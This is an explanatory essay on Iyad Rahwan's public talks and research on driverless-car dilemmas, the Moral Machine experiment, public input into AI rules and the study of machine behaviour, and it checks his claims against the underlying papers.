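# Iyad Rahwan's public talks and interviews on AI ethics and governance

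## The 2016 TEDx talk: driverless cars as a problem of cooperation

Iyad Rahwan is a computer and social scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) affects the way people decide, work and cooperate. He is from Aleppo and earned his doctorate at the University of Melbourne. He later joined the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he led the Scalable Cooperation group and was an associate professor until June 2020, according to MIT's profile, *Iyad Rahwan*. In April 2019, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced in *New Director* (2019) that he would head its new Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin. He started there before his MIT professorship ended and still directs the center.

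The list on Rahwan's website, *Selected Writings by Iyad Rahwan*, includes opinion pieces in the New York Times and the Boston Globe, interviews with Quanta Magazine and Der Spiegel, a keynote at the Abu Dhabi Culture Summit and appearances in documentaries. He still gives interviews, including one in his institute's magazine, *SPOTLIGHT 2026* (2026), headlined "We need to anticipate the traffic jams of AI before they happen". Many of the talks and articles popularise papers that he wrote with colleagues, and a talk can leave out conditions stated in the paper. He left some out of his 2016 TEDxCambridge talk, where he argued that the ethics of driverless cars is a problem of getting people to cooperate.

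### The argument of the talk

Rahwan began *What Moral Decisions Should Driverless Cars Make?* with the death toll on the roads, about 35,000 people a year in the United States and 1.2 million worldwide. Driverless cars could eliminate 90% of accidents by removing human error. He then asked the audience to imagine riding in a driverless car in 2030 when it has a mechanical failure and cannot stop. The car will hit a group of pedestrians unless it swerves, which would kill one bystander. In a second version, the car can miss the pedestrians only by swerving into a wall, which would kill the passenger. Rahwan took the case from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

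Rahwan himself raised the obvious objection that no real accident offers two or three options that are each certain to kill someone. He answered that this takes the scenario too literally. A real car will estimate the probability of hitting one group if it steers one way, and how much that manoeuvre raises the risk to its passengers or to other drivers. The calculation is more complicated than in the scenario, but it still trades one person's safety against another's.

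Others would prefer to wait until the cars are perfectly safe. Rahwan imagined that engineers could eliminate 99% of accidents within ten years but needed another 50 years for the last 1%. At 1.2 million deaths a year, he said, 60 million people would die during those 50 years. This total slightly overstates the deaths that waiting would cause. Cars that prevented 99% of those deaths would save 59.4 million people, and cars that prevented 90% would save 54 million. Both figures also assume that every driver in the world switches on the first day. Even a much smaller figure would support his point that choosing to wait also leads to deaths.

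So cars must make trade-offs, and somebody has to decide which ones. Rahwan described two approaches. A car that followed Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, would minimise total harm, even if that meant killing a bystander or its own passenger. A car that followed Immanuel Kant would obey duties such as the duty not to kill, so it would never swerve into anyone, even if staying on course killed more people. In a survey Rahwan had run with two colleagues, most people sided with Bentham, but they wanted other people to buy the Bentham cars while they bought cars that would protect them at all costs.

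Rahwan called this a social dilemma, a situation in which everyone ends up worse off if each person does what is best for themselves. He compared it to a shared pasture described by the nineteenth-century English economist William Forster Lloyd. If each farmer brings three sheep, the grass grows back. If one farmer adds a sheep, that farmer does a little better and nobody is noticeably harmed, but if they all add one, the pasture fails. With driverless cars, the shared resource is public safety, and choosing a car that favours its owner is like adding a sheep.

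In an invented example, a self-protecting car lowers its owner's risk by one unit but raises the combined risk of everyone else by three. Choosing self-protection makes each owner one unit safer, whatever the others do. But if all owners choose it, the other cars add about three units to each owner's risk, leaving each about two units worse off than if nobody had chosen it.

Rahwan thought the problem with driverless cars was new, and "a little bit more insidious", because no individual has to make the selfish choice. Manufacturers may program cars to maximise their customers' safety, and the cars may then learn on their own that this means slightly more risk for pedestrians. He called the result the tragedy of the algorithmic commons.

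The comparison with the pasture is weak in one respect, because all of Lloyd's farmers own sheep and so all of them lose when the grass is gone. A pedestrian who never rides in a car bears the added risk and gets none of the protection, while a frequent passenger who seldom walks may benefit overall even when everyone buys self-protecting cars. For these two people the problem is fairness, and appeals to mutual advantage will not solve it. *Autonomous Vehicles Business Ethics and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* (2020) argues that a principle of fairness in distributing risk rules out cars that systematically prioritize their occupants over the people in other vehicles, whatever most buyers prefer.

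Societies usually solve social dilemmas with rules that bind everyone, and Rahwan saw the appeal of such a rule for driverless cars. A buyer whose car might sacrifice them in a very rare case would at least know that everyone else had accepted the same terms. But people in the survey opposed such a law and said they would not buy the cars it required. Rahwan admitted that he had no final answer, but he said society should agree on trade-offs and find ways to enforce them. As a start, his students had built the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. He closed by calling the regulation of driverless cars "not only a technological problem but also a societal cooperation problem".

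### What the survey found

The survey appeared in *Science* in June 2016 as *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) ran six online studies between June and November 2015, with a total of 1,928 participants, all living in the United States. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and paid each 25 cents. They excluded anyone who failed a simple question about the scenario, typically about a tenth of the sample, and adjusted for age and sex because younger men were keener on driverless cars.

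| Study | Participants | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with 1 to 100 pedestrians to save | 23% approved when the sacrifice saved one pedestrian; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each type of car? (with a family member aboard) | Median 19 out of 100 for harm-minimising, 50 for self-protecting |
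| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points between algorithms | A car that kills its passenger to save ten: median 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce the sacrifice? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario; at its highest, between 33 and 46 out of 100 |
| 6 | 393 | Would you buy a car under such a law, or without one? | Median likelihood 21 with the law, 59 without |

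(The ranges for study 5 are a 95% confidence interval, the margin of statistical error around an average.)

In the talk, Rahwan gets the direction of every result right but exaggerates some of them. He says that people answered "Absolutely not" when asked whether they would buy harm-minimising cars. In the paper, they gave these cars low ratings, but they rated the self-protecting car only 50, and many were unsure about buying any driverless car. The figure of 19 also comes from people who had just imagined a relative dying beside them. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) interprets the chart for the same study as showing a slight preference for the harm-minimising car among people who pictured themselves alone, and points out that most cars carry only a driver. Rahwan also says that people answered "no" on regulation, but their average rating was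 only somewhat below the middle of the scale.

The talk adds Bentham and Kant, neither of whom is named in the paper. Participants in the first study rated how cars should behave on a scale from protecting the passenger at all costs to minimising casualties. In the case of the wall, a Kantian car and a selfish car both carry straight on. They differ when carrying straight on would kill the passenger and swerving would kill a pedestrian, because the selfish car swerves and the Kantian car does not. The first study therefore shows that people rank saving lives above protecting the passenger, but not that they considered Kant's view and rejected it.

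### How a safety law could cost lives

The paper's most surprising claim is that a law requiring harm-minimising cars could increase deaths, because people who disliked the law would go on driving themselves. Invented numbers make the mechanism easy to follow. Say human driving causes 100 deaths a year. If everyone used self-protecting driverless cars there would be 12, and if everyone used harm-minimising ones there would be 10. Without a law, 80% of people switch to driverless cars, all of them self-protecting. With the law, only 40% switch. If deaths rise and fall in proportion to each kind of driving, the totals are:

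- without the law, 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 100 = 29.6 deaths
- with the law, 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 64 deaths

The law makes each driverless car better but more than doubles the number of deaths. Changing one assumption at a time shows which assumptions the result depends on.

| Invented case | Deaths without the law | Deaths with the law |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 29.6 | 64 |
| The law does not affect adoption (80% either way) | 29.6 | 28 |
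| Harm-minimising cars never kill anyone | 29.6 | 60 |
| The choice of crash rule makes a large difference (90 and 70 deaths at full use) | 92 | 88 |

The extra deaths under the law result almost entirely from the fall in adoption, which even a perfect harm-minimising car could not offset. In the original case, the law stops saving lives once adoption drops below about 78%, less than two points under the initial 80%. The last row shows that the law increases deaths only if the choice of crash rule also matters little compared with the gain from replacing human drivers. When the law halves adoption, it increases deaths unless harm-minimising cars would prevent at least twice as many deaths at full use as self-protecting ones. They prevent three times as many in the last row (30 against 10), but barely more in the original case (90 against 88).

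Bonnefon and colleagues wrote about the law delaying adoption, a milder possibility than a permanent drop. In the same invented world, each year that adoption stays at 40% leads to 34.4 extra deaths. Once adoption recovers to 80%, the law saves 1.6 lives a year, so offsetting one year's delay takes over 21 years. A government could still choose the law if it expected the reluctance to fade quickly.

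The survey is weak evidence that refusals would cause a drop as large as the one in the example. A median rating of 21 out of 100 does not mean that 21% of people would buy the car. The participants had no experience with driverless cars, and they were asked the question right after a description of their own death or their child's. The last study also could not separate dislike of government rules from fear of being sacrificed, since either would lower someone's rating of the regulated car. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that the gap reflected opinion "at the very beginning of a new public issue" and might not persist.

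Buyers also have reason to reconsider for their own safety. CNRS News, the magazine of the French national research agency, distinguishes the relative risk of being the one who dies in a crash from the absolute risk of being in a crash at all. A self-driving car could cut the absolute risk to a tenth. Someone who drives themselves because a self-driving car might sacrifice them in a rare case has probably chosen the more dangerous car. Vivid cases encourage this kind of mistake, but information and familiarity can correct it, whereas they could not resolve a real conflict of interest.

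Carmakers have at least acted as if the fear matters. In October 2016 Christoph von Hugo, a manager at Mercedes-Benz, told the magazine Car and Driver that the company's future cars would save the person in the car first. The company then said that he had been quoted out of context, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives.

### Are the dilemmas too unrealistic to matter?

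Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who worked at MIT and at the robot makers iRobot and Rethink Robotics, thinks the whole subject is a distraction. In *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*, he asks readers how often they have had to choose which group of people to drive into. Since the answer for them and everyone they know is never, he calls the dilemma "a made up question that will have no practical impact". He argues that cars cannot tell nuns from robbers, and that engineers should work on making them see the road properly.

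Later writers added to the case. *What About Applied Fairness?* (2018) argues that the best way to deal with trolley problems is to make them rarer by building safer cars, and that developers could probably not use a correct answer even if they had one. A review, *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), collects similar doubts about whether a car could detect such a situation or control its response reliably. It notes that industry reports seldom discuss these cases. One exception is a safety report from Nuro about its earlier delivery vehicles. These vehicles carried no people, so one could be sacrificed with its cargo without harming a passenger.

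Rahwan has answered the objection in general terms, without naming Brooks. In an interview with Danielle Muoio, *This MIT professor says there is still one huge challenge*, he conceded that the scenarios look unrealistic and said that nobody will build a car that values a child at one and a half adults. He told her that "the overall principle that an algorithm has to use to decide relative risk" is what needs an answer. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan later made the argument to engineers in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. They argue that a car designed only to avoid crashes has no basis for choosing once every available path is likely to hurt someone.

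The best support for this reply comes from Goodall, an engineer who wants to drop the trolley problem. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes a Google patent for software that decides whether a car stuck behind a truck should change lanes to see the traffic light. The software multiplies how bad each possible event would be by its probability. In the patent's example, hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, for a penalty of 2. The figures are only illustrations, but someone has to decide that the first event is five times as bad as the second, and better sensing can't settle that.

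In Goodall's second example, which involves no emergency, a car driving between a large truck and a small car can reduce the expected harm by keeping closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers then have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and nobody has asked the drivers of small cars whether they agree. Brooks's argument does not apply to choices like this one, which a car makes on every trip, though he is right that people almost never face the forced choice and that it should not determine the design of a car.

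But if the real issue is small shifts in risk, Rahwan's survey did not measure how people feel about them, because the outcomes in its scenarios were certain, as the paper acknowledges. A person who would refuse a car that might deliberately kill them could be quite relaxed about one that drives ten centimetres closer to a truck. This defence therefore preserves the claim that driverless cars need ethical rules, but leaves much less support for the claim that people will reject the fair rules, and for the backfire argument that depends on it.

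Brooks and Rahwan also agree more than the tone of the criticism suggests. Brooks expects the public to reject driverless cars that kill even ten people a year in the United States, although human drivers kill 35,000, and he expects the delay to cost lives. Rahwan describes a similar backfire with a different cause. Brooks also describes a social dilemma that doesn't involve a crash. An owner who can't find a parking space could have the car circle the block while they shop, which is convenient for the owner but would fill the streets with empty cars if everyone did it. Rahwan's thesis about cooperation may be easier to defend with that example than with the one he used.

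Brooks came closer than Rahwan to describing how driverless cars would arrive. Rahwan's talk and survey were mostly about private buyers choosing a car, while Brooks expected an early use to be ride-hailing in limited parts of major cities. Companies such as Waymo now sell driverless rides in several American cities. Some people are therefore willing to ride without a driver, but this is little evidence of whether people would accept a car that might sacrifice them, because passengers do not choose the crash rules and are unlikely to know them. These fleets operate only in selected areas, so their safety record cannot settle whether the promise of 90% fewer accidents holds for all roads and weather. The operator and the software developer now make the choice that the survey put to buyers, and Rahwan called this version of the dilemma more insidious.

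## Why the public should have a say in AI, and how far

When a company sets the rules for how its driverless cars act in a crash, the pedestrians those cars put at risk have no say. Rahwan thinks society should negotiate such rules openly and then check that the machines follow them. He made this case in a talk at TEDxCambridgeSalon in January 2018, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page. The MIT Media Lab's *Why we need a new, algorithmic social contract* says he compared regulating machines with regulating humans and explored how to put society in the loop of intelligent machines. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), a paper that grew out of his August 2016 blog post, had already set out the argument in detail.

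### From a human in the loop to society in the loop

Engineers speak of a human-in-the-loop when a person supervises an automated system and can correct it. In the paper, Rahwan gives that person two jobs. The first is to catch errors. A credit-scoring program may turn down an adult because someone mistyped their age, and a person who sees the applicant's photograph can spot the mistake. The second is to be accountable. Nobody has found a way to punish an algorithm, but a person who will bear the consequences of any harm has a reason to prevent it.

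Both jobs are easiest when everyone agrees on what the system is for. A pilot supervising an autopilot shares the passengers' goal of landing safely, but the millions of people who read a news feed have no common goal. Similarly, a supervisor can confirm that a driverless car follows its rule for dividing risk between passengers and pedestrians, but can't determine whether the rule is fair by monitoring the car.

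Rahwan draws on social contract theory. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that a ruler's power is legitimate because people consent to it so that someone will enforce their agreements with one another. Later versions of the theory also made the ruler answerable to the people. Rahwan thinks that some algorithms now have this kind of power over parts of people's lives, whether or not a government runs them. He therefore wants an algorithmic social contract, in which the people affected by an algorithm agree on what it may do, who benefits and who loses. He writes this as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract", where SITL is society-in-the-loop and HITL is human-in-the-loop.

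Society would have to agree on how to trade values against each other, such as security against privacy. It would also have to agree on who gains and who loses, for instance how to divide the safety benefits of driverless cars between passengers and pedestrians. Speed limits already involve this kind of tradeoff. A limit of zero would end road deaths but also driving, so regulators look for a balance that people can accept. That balance is harder to find with algorithms, because their designers have many more settings to choose from and the software may shift the balance as it learns.

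Rahwan describes three steps towards such a contract. First, people must state their values in a form that engineers can use, which ethicists and lawyers often fail to do. Second, once someone has measured the harms to outsiders, people must negotiate the trade-offs. Third, someone must check that the algorithm complies, by auditing its behaviour or using other algorithms to monitor it. The process is slow, and is more like public comment on a law than a vote on each decision a machine makes.

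Negotiation looks like the hardest step, because the methods Rahwan lists for it can give opposite answers. Computational social choice combines people's preferences by a formal rule, much as an election does. Leben instead asks what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian, and answers that they would make the worst position as good as possible. Suppose a car can take a path on which one pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying, or a path on which five people each have a 50% chance. Leben's rule selects the second path because nobody there faces more than a 50% risk, although an average of 2.5 people would die, compared with 0.9 on the first. Most voters would probably choose the first. Society therefore has to agree on a method of negotiation before it can negotiate, and the formula does not help it choose one.

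Rahwan seems to expect much of the public's say in AI to come through ordinary politics. In the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Iyad Rahwan*, he said that politics, the public sphere and constitutional rights are all attempts to negotiate the "utility function of society", meaning its overall ranking of outcomes. A survey of public values would be one contribution to that process.

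### What the Moral Machine measured

The Moral Machine, which went online in June 2016, was Rahwan's largest attempt at the first step. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), a *Nature* paper that Rahwan co-wrote, reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. More than two million people had taken part, according to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* (2018).

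Visitors judged crashes in sessions of 13. In each one, the car had to stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. A group had one to five characters, drawn from 20 types that included a baby, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. One crash in each session was entirely random. The other 12 tested six contrasts, with two crashes for each:

- men or women
- young or old
- fit or unfit
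- high or low social status
- humans or pets
- more or fewer characters

The software also varied three factors at random: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This produced about 26 million possible crashes. Because the factors varied at random, the researchers could isolate the effect of each one by averaging over the others.

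Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters over old ones about three times in four, a difference of 0.49 in the probability of being spared. They showed weaker preferences for sparing women, fit people and people of high status. When the researchers compared single characters, visitors most favoured sparing babies, girls, boys and pregnant women, and they favoured dogs over criminals. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. Men, for example, also favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did.

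Answers differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and people there had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence, and people there cared more about sparing women and fit people and less about putting humans before pets. Respondents from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those from more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more.

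The visitors chose to take part, so they may not represent their countries. Awad and colleagues took some reassurance from the cultural patterns, which careless clicking was unlikely to produce. But if every country's visitors were unusually keen on technology, the differences between countries could be real even though each country's figure was wrong. National samples also ranged from 101 to 448,125 respondents. The researchers warned policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

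### Did the forced choices create the preferences?

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which group would die and could not say that the car should ignore who the people were. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that people appeared to want unequal treatment because this option was missing. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one feature at a time. Some had to choose which group to save, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's. The others could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when equality was an option, 97.9% chose it, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people.

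In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's study because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The third option, equal treatment, could just as well have described a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had foreseen the problem and run a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option did mention killing. Support for equality dropped by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Awad and colleagues attributed the drop to the wording, but the second study also recruited its participants from a different website and only in the United States. Even with the harsher wording, 92.6% wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted them to ignore status. Equality lost its majority only on lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred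 to spare people who obeyed the law.

The reply also argues that visitors who thought age should not count could have ignored it, and that if millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared. This is wrong unless almost everyone ignored age. If 49% of visitors always spared the young and the other 51% paid no attention to age, the young would still be spared about three times in four, which gives the published score of 0.49. More than a million people could have wanted cars that ignore age without it showing in the average.

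The better evidence in the reply comes from a page that visitors could open after their session. It had a slider for each of the nine factors, and the middle position meant treating both sides equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the middle was the most common position for gender, fitness and social status, although the same people's earlier choices had favoured high-status characters. Their answers on age leaned clearly towards the young. Each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards that estimate.

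Both teams' data therefore show that people who are asked directly do not want cars to weigh gender, fitness or status. The data still conflict on age. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 89.9% rejected a car that considered personal features, but this does little to resolve the conflict, because the car considered age, gender and status together and people may have objected to only one of them. Since regulators write general rules, Bigman and Gray's questions about rules are probably the better guide to what people would support as law. Judgements about particular crashes may better predict how people will react when a car kills a child, a backlash that Awad and colleagues had warned was inevitable.

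### What a poll can decide

Even a perfect measurement of public preferences would not show that those preferences are right. Bigman and Gray imagine a Moral Machine that forces people to choose between Black and white pedestrians. The results might reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take that as a reason to build racist cars. The real Moral Machine produced a similar result when its respondents ranked criminals below dogs.

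Rahwan had already argued for limiting the role of public opinion in 2017, before any of the results came out. He drew on Walter Lippmann, an American journalist who wrote in the 1920s that public opinion "does not reason, investigate, invent, persuade, bargain or settle". No one can be well informed on every policy question, and a doctor knows little more than anyone else about monetary policy. Lippmann wanted the public only to check the use of power, relying on experts who disagreed with one another to make the issues understandable. Rahwan saw a lot of merit in this but thought Lippmann had missed that the public also shapes moral values and norms. Experts can tell people that exercise improves health, but they cannot dictate how much health should matter compared with other things. The public's values should then influence the standards by which society judges both experts and algorithms.

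This gives the public a say over ends and leaves much of the choice of means to experts. The distinction is hard to apply to the Moral Machine, because deciding whether a car should favour children means both making a value judgement and choosing a specific rule for a machine. In the 2018 paper, Awad and colleagues wrote that public preferences should not necessarily be the main arbiter of policy, and they defended measuring them on practical grounds, since people who reject the rules may refuse the cars. Yet they also looked forward to a community deciding what is right and to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences".

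Rahwan was clearer in a September 2026 interview with BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, published as *What does it take to design Generative AI responsibly?* He said public opinion is essential but "is not automatic policy", and called this a central lesson of the Moral Machine. Measuring what millions of people prefer shows what they will accept and where they will dispute a decision's legitimacy, he said, but "it does not tell you what is right". He wanted "genuine deliberation about values" to address that question. The Moral Machine did not allow for such deliberation, because visitors judged its crash scenarios without having to hear anyone else's reasons.

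### Did the findings reach policymakers?

In the same interview, Rahwan said that the Moral Machine's findings "entered German and European policy discussions years ahead of real autonomy". The dates make this doubtful for Germany's best-known rules. The German transport ministry's ethics commission first met on 30 September 2016, about three months after the Moral Machine website opened. The minister and the commission's chairman presented its report on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). The government adopted a plan to implement the rules on 23 August, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. *Nature* published the Moral Machine results online on 24 October 2018, 16 months after the report.

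The bibliography of the report, BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), lists the 2016 survey by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan but not the Moral Machine. No one from the Moral Machine team spoke at the commission's expert hearing in January 2017. Some of the commissioners may have known the website, and later German discussions may have drawn on the results. But the published findings could not have shaped the 2017 rules. Awad and colleagues instead used the rules to interpret their findings.

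The European case is stronger. The European Commission's expert group worked from June 2019 to June 2020, after the Moral Machine results were published, and its chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, was one of the study's authors. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), the group's report, discusses the public debate about dilemmas and recommends involving the public in deciding how to handle them. But it does not adopt the Moral Machine's rankings, and it calls for less attention to dilemmas and more to everyday safety.

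| Question | Moral Machine visitors | German rules, 2017 | European report, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives or fewer? | Strong preference for saving more | Programming to reduce injuries in general may be justifiable; offsetting one victim against another is prohibited | No fixed rule; the outcome should follow from a fair distribution of risk |
| Young or old? | Strong preference for the young | Any distinction by age is prohibited | No ranking by age; cars may take more care around children because their movements are harder to predict |
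| Pedestrians or passengers? | Weak preference for pedestrians | People who create the risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved | Cars may have to give more protection to vulnerable road users |

On the first question, the German position is stricter than Awad and colleagues suggested. They wrote that the rules leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. In the BMVI report, the commission accepted programming that minimises casualties if it lowers the risk for every road user equally, and compared this with vaccination, which benefits everyone in advance although it will harm a few. But the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several others. It could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in immediate danger and it can save only some of them.

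The European group looked at risk over many journeys instead of ranking victims. Suppose cyclists account for 2% of the time people spend on the road but 8% of deaths. Their share of the harm is then four times their share of exposure. A regulator could require cars to slow down near them or give them more room, provided that the total harm to other road users does not rise. Bonnefon and colleagues expected a car's behaviour in a dilemma to emerge from rules like this. Children could get extra protection, as most Moral Machine visitors wanted, but because they are unpredictable rather than because their lives count for more.

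Rahwan's statement is therefore fair if he means that his team's work helped put crash dilemmas on the agenda, but the two reports do not support the claim that the public's answers influenced the rules. The visitors' preference on age was among their strongest, yet the German commission ruled against it before the results appeared, and the European group endorsed the commission's prohibition afterwards.

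### Asking the public about a chatbot's values

AI developers face a similar question about how chatbots should behave. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes the Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants from its models. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers recruited about 1,000 people who could read English. They lived in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking.

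OpenAI then had one of its own models rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, and the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. That figure probably overstates how closely the Model Spec itself matches people's preferences. The document is often vague enough to support several rankings, and the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have relied on what people tend to like where the document was unclear. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

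The researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, names political content as an area where the guidance changed. Changes to the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules were the least likely to pass. OpenAI has since said it is investing in this kind of public feedback.

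In Rahwan's terms, OpenAI asked the public to articulate values but handled the negotiation itself. It had reason to be cautious because the participants judged single replies and did not have to consider the effect of a model giving the same reply to millions of people. A person might reasonably like a persuasive political message in one conversation and still oppose a system that could mass-produce them. But the participants had no chance to weigh that trade-off, and OpenAI did not go back to ask them whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

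## Why AI should be studied by its behaviour

Once a society has agreed on what an algorithm may do, someone has to check that it complies. Rahwan wants researchers to observe what AI systems do among people and other machines, much as biologists observe animals, because he thinks reading the code is a poor way to check. He calls this science machine behaviour. The idea took shape in October 2017, when he and Manuel Cebrian, a colleague at the MIT Media Lab, were looking for a way to describe their work. In *The Anthropologist of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2019 interview in Quanta Magazine, Rahwan recalled wondering why his friend Iain Couzin, who studies animal behaviour, was not studying online bots as well. By the time of the interview, Rahwan and 22 co-authors, from fields as different as robotics and anthropology, had made the case for the new science in *Nature*.

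### What counts as behaviour

In the interview, Rahwan said the field covers any machine whose behaviour is "not completely derivable from its design". This excludes a washing machine, whose behaviour he called uninteresting because engineers can describe almost everything it will do, including how it will break down. A program that only reposts other people's messages is not very intelligent, but its effects depend on who reads the posts and which other programs repost them, and nobody can work that out from its rules.

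By this definition, a machine can become interesting because of its surroundings. If a million washing machines all waited for the price of electricity to fall and then started at once, they could strain the power grid even though each one did what its designers intended.

*Machine behaviour*, a 2019 *Nature* paper by Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, gives several reasons why an AI system's code is a poor guide to its effects. A short training program can produce a model so complex that its makers cannot explain its outputs. Companies usually keep the code and the training data secret. Even someone who had both could not foresee everything the system would do once it interacted with people and other algorithms. Trading programs, for example, react to one another faster than any human can, and their interactions have led to flash crashes, which are sudden price falls that nobody planned.

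Rahwan and Cebrian also give a mathematical reason in Nautilus' *Machine Behavior Needs to Be an Academic Discipline*, writing that Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed it is impossible to guarantee certain properties of an algorithm without running it. This overstates the result, which is that no single method can give the right answer for every program. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program. Running a program does not guarantee these properties either, because a program that has behaved well a million times may fail on the next input. The practical reasons in the *Nature* paper are stronger.

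### Four questions about one car

The paper takes its framework from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a Dutch biologist who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973. Tinbergen asked four questions about any animal behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how the individual develops it, how it helps the animal survive and reproduce, and how it evolved. Rahwan and his co-authors ask similar questions about machines, using the driverless car as an example for each.

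| Question | Possible explanation | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | The sensors misjudge the distance to a bicycle | Better sensors |
| Development | Engineers trained the software on roads with few cyclists | New training data, sent out in an update |
| Function | Closer passes shorten trips, so the car sells well and rivals copy it | A rule that binds every carmaker |
| Evolution | Several carmakers built on shared software that someone first wrote for motorways | A correction to the shared software |

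All four explanations could be true of the same car. Engineers looking for a fault would probably replace the sensors or retrain the software, but as long as closer passes win customers, carmakers have a reason to bring them back. Rahwan and colleagues think computer scientists have made good progress on mechanism and development but paid less attention to function and evolution. They add that machines evolve very differently from animals. A single update can copy a change to millions of cars at once, and a patent can stop a useful change from spreading.

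### Two carmakers with the same death toll

In another example Rahwan gave Quanta, driverless vehicles have eliminated 90% of fatal accidents, but one carmaker's vehicles kill far fewer passengers than the others and twice as many pedestrians. As an illustration with invented numbers, two carmakers might have fleets of the same size, each involved in 60 deaths a year.

| | Passengers killed | Pedestrians killed | Total |
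|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Maker B | 20 | 40 | 60 |

A regulator that looks only at total deaths has to treat the two makers alike, although Maker B's cars kill twice as many pedestrians. Buyers have a reason to prefer Maker B, because its cars halve their own risk. If all of Maker A's customers switched, passenger deaths would fall from 60 to 40 a year, and pedestrian deaths would rise from 60 to 80. This is the social dilemma from Rahwan's 2016 talk, and the regulator would miss it because total deaths would stay at 120.

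A carmaker could endanger cyclists without intending to. In MIT Media Lab's *Studying the behavior of AI*, Rahwan's group describes a hypothetical car that moves three inches to the right, within its lane, whenever a big truck pulls up on its left. This protects the passengers but could kill a cyclist on the right. Over a million rides, Rahwan said, such a car might kill three times as many cyclists as another model. When a car is engineered to be safe, he asked, "safe for whom?"

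To catch this, regulators would have to make carmakers report who died as well as how many. They would also need an agreed standard for how cars may divide the risk, and information on where the cars drove. If Maker B's customers lived in city centres and Maker A's in suburbs, Maker B's cars might meet twice as many pedestrians and kill twice as many with identical software. Small counts would be weak evidence, because a difference between two deaths and four could easily be chance.

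Rahwan said that economists and other quantitative social scientists could do this kind of analysis without knowing anything about the engineering. They could find the gap and rule out explanations such as city driving, but correcting it would take someone who knows how the car works.

### Algorithm auditors and defeat devices

Rahwan had already argued in 2017 that transparency should mean being able to observe what an algorithm does, because its source code reveals little. He cited the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, who found that web searches for names common among African Americans brought up advertisements suggesting that the person had an arrest record. An advertising system could produce that pattern by learning which advertisements people click, and its code might never mention race.

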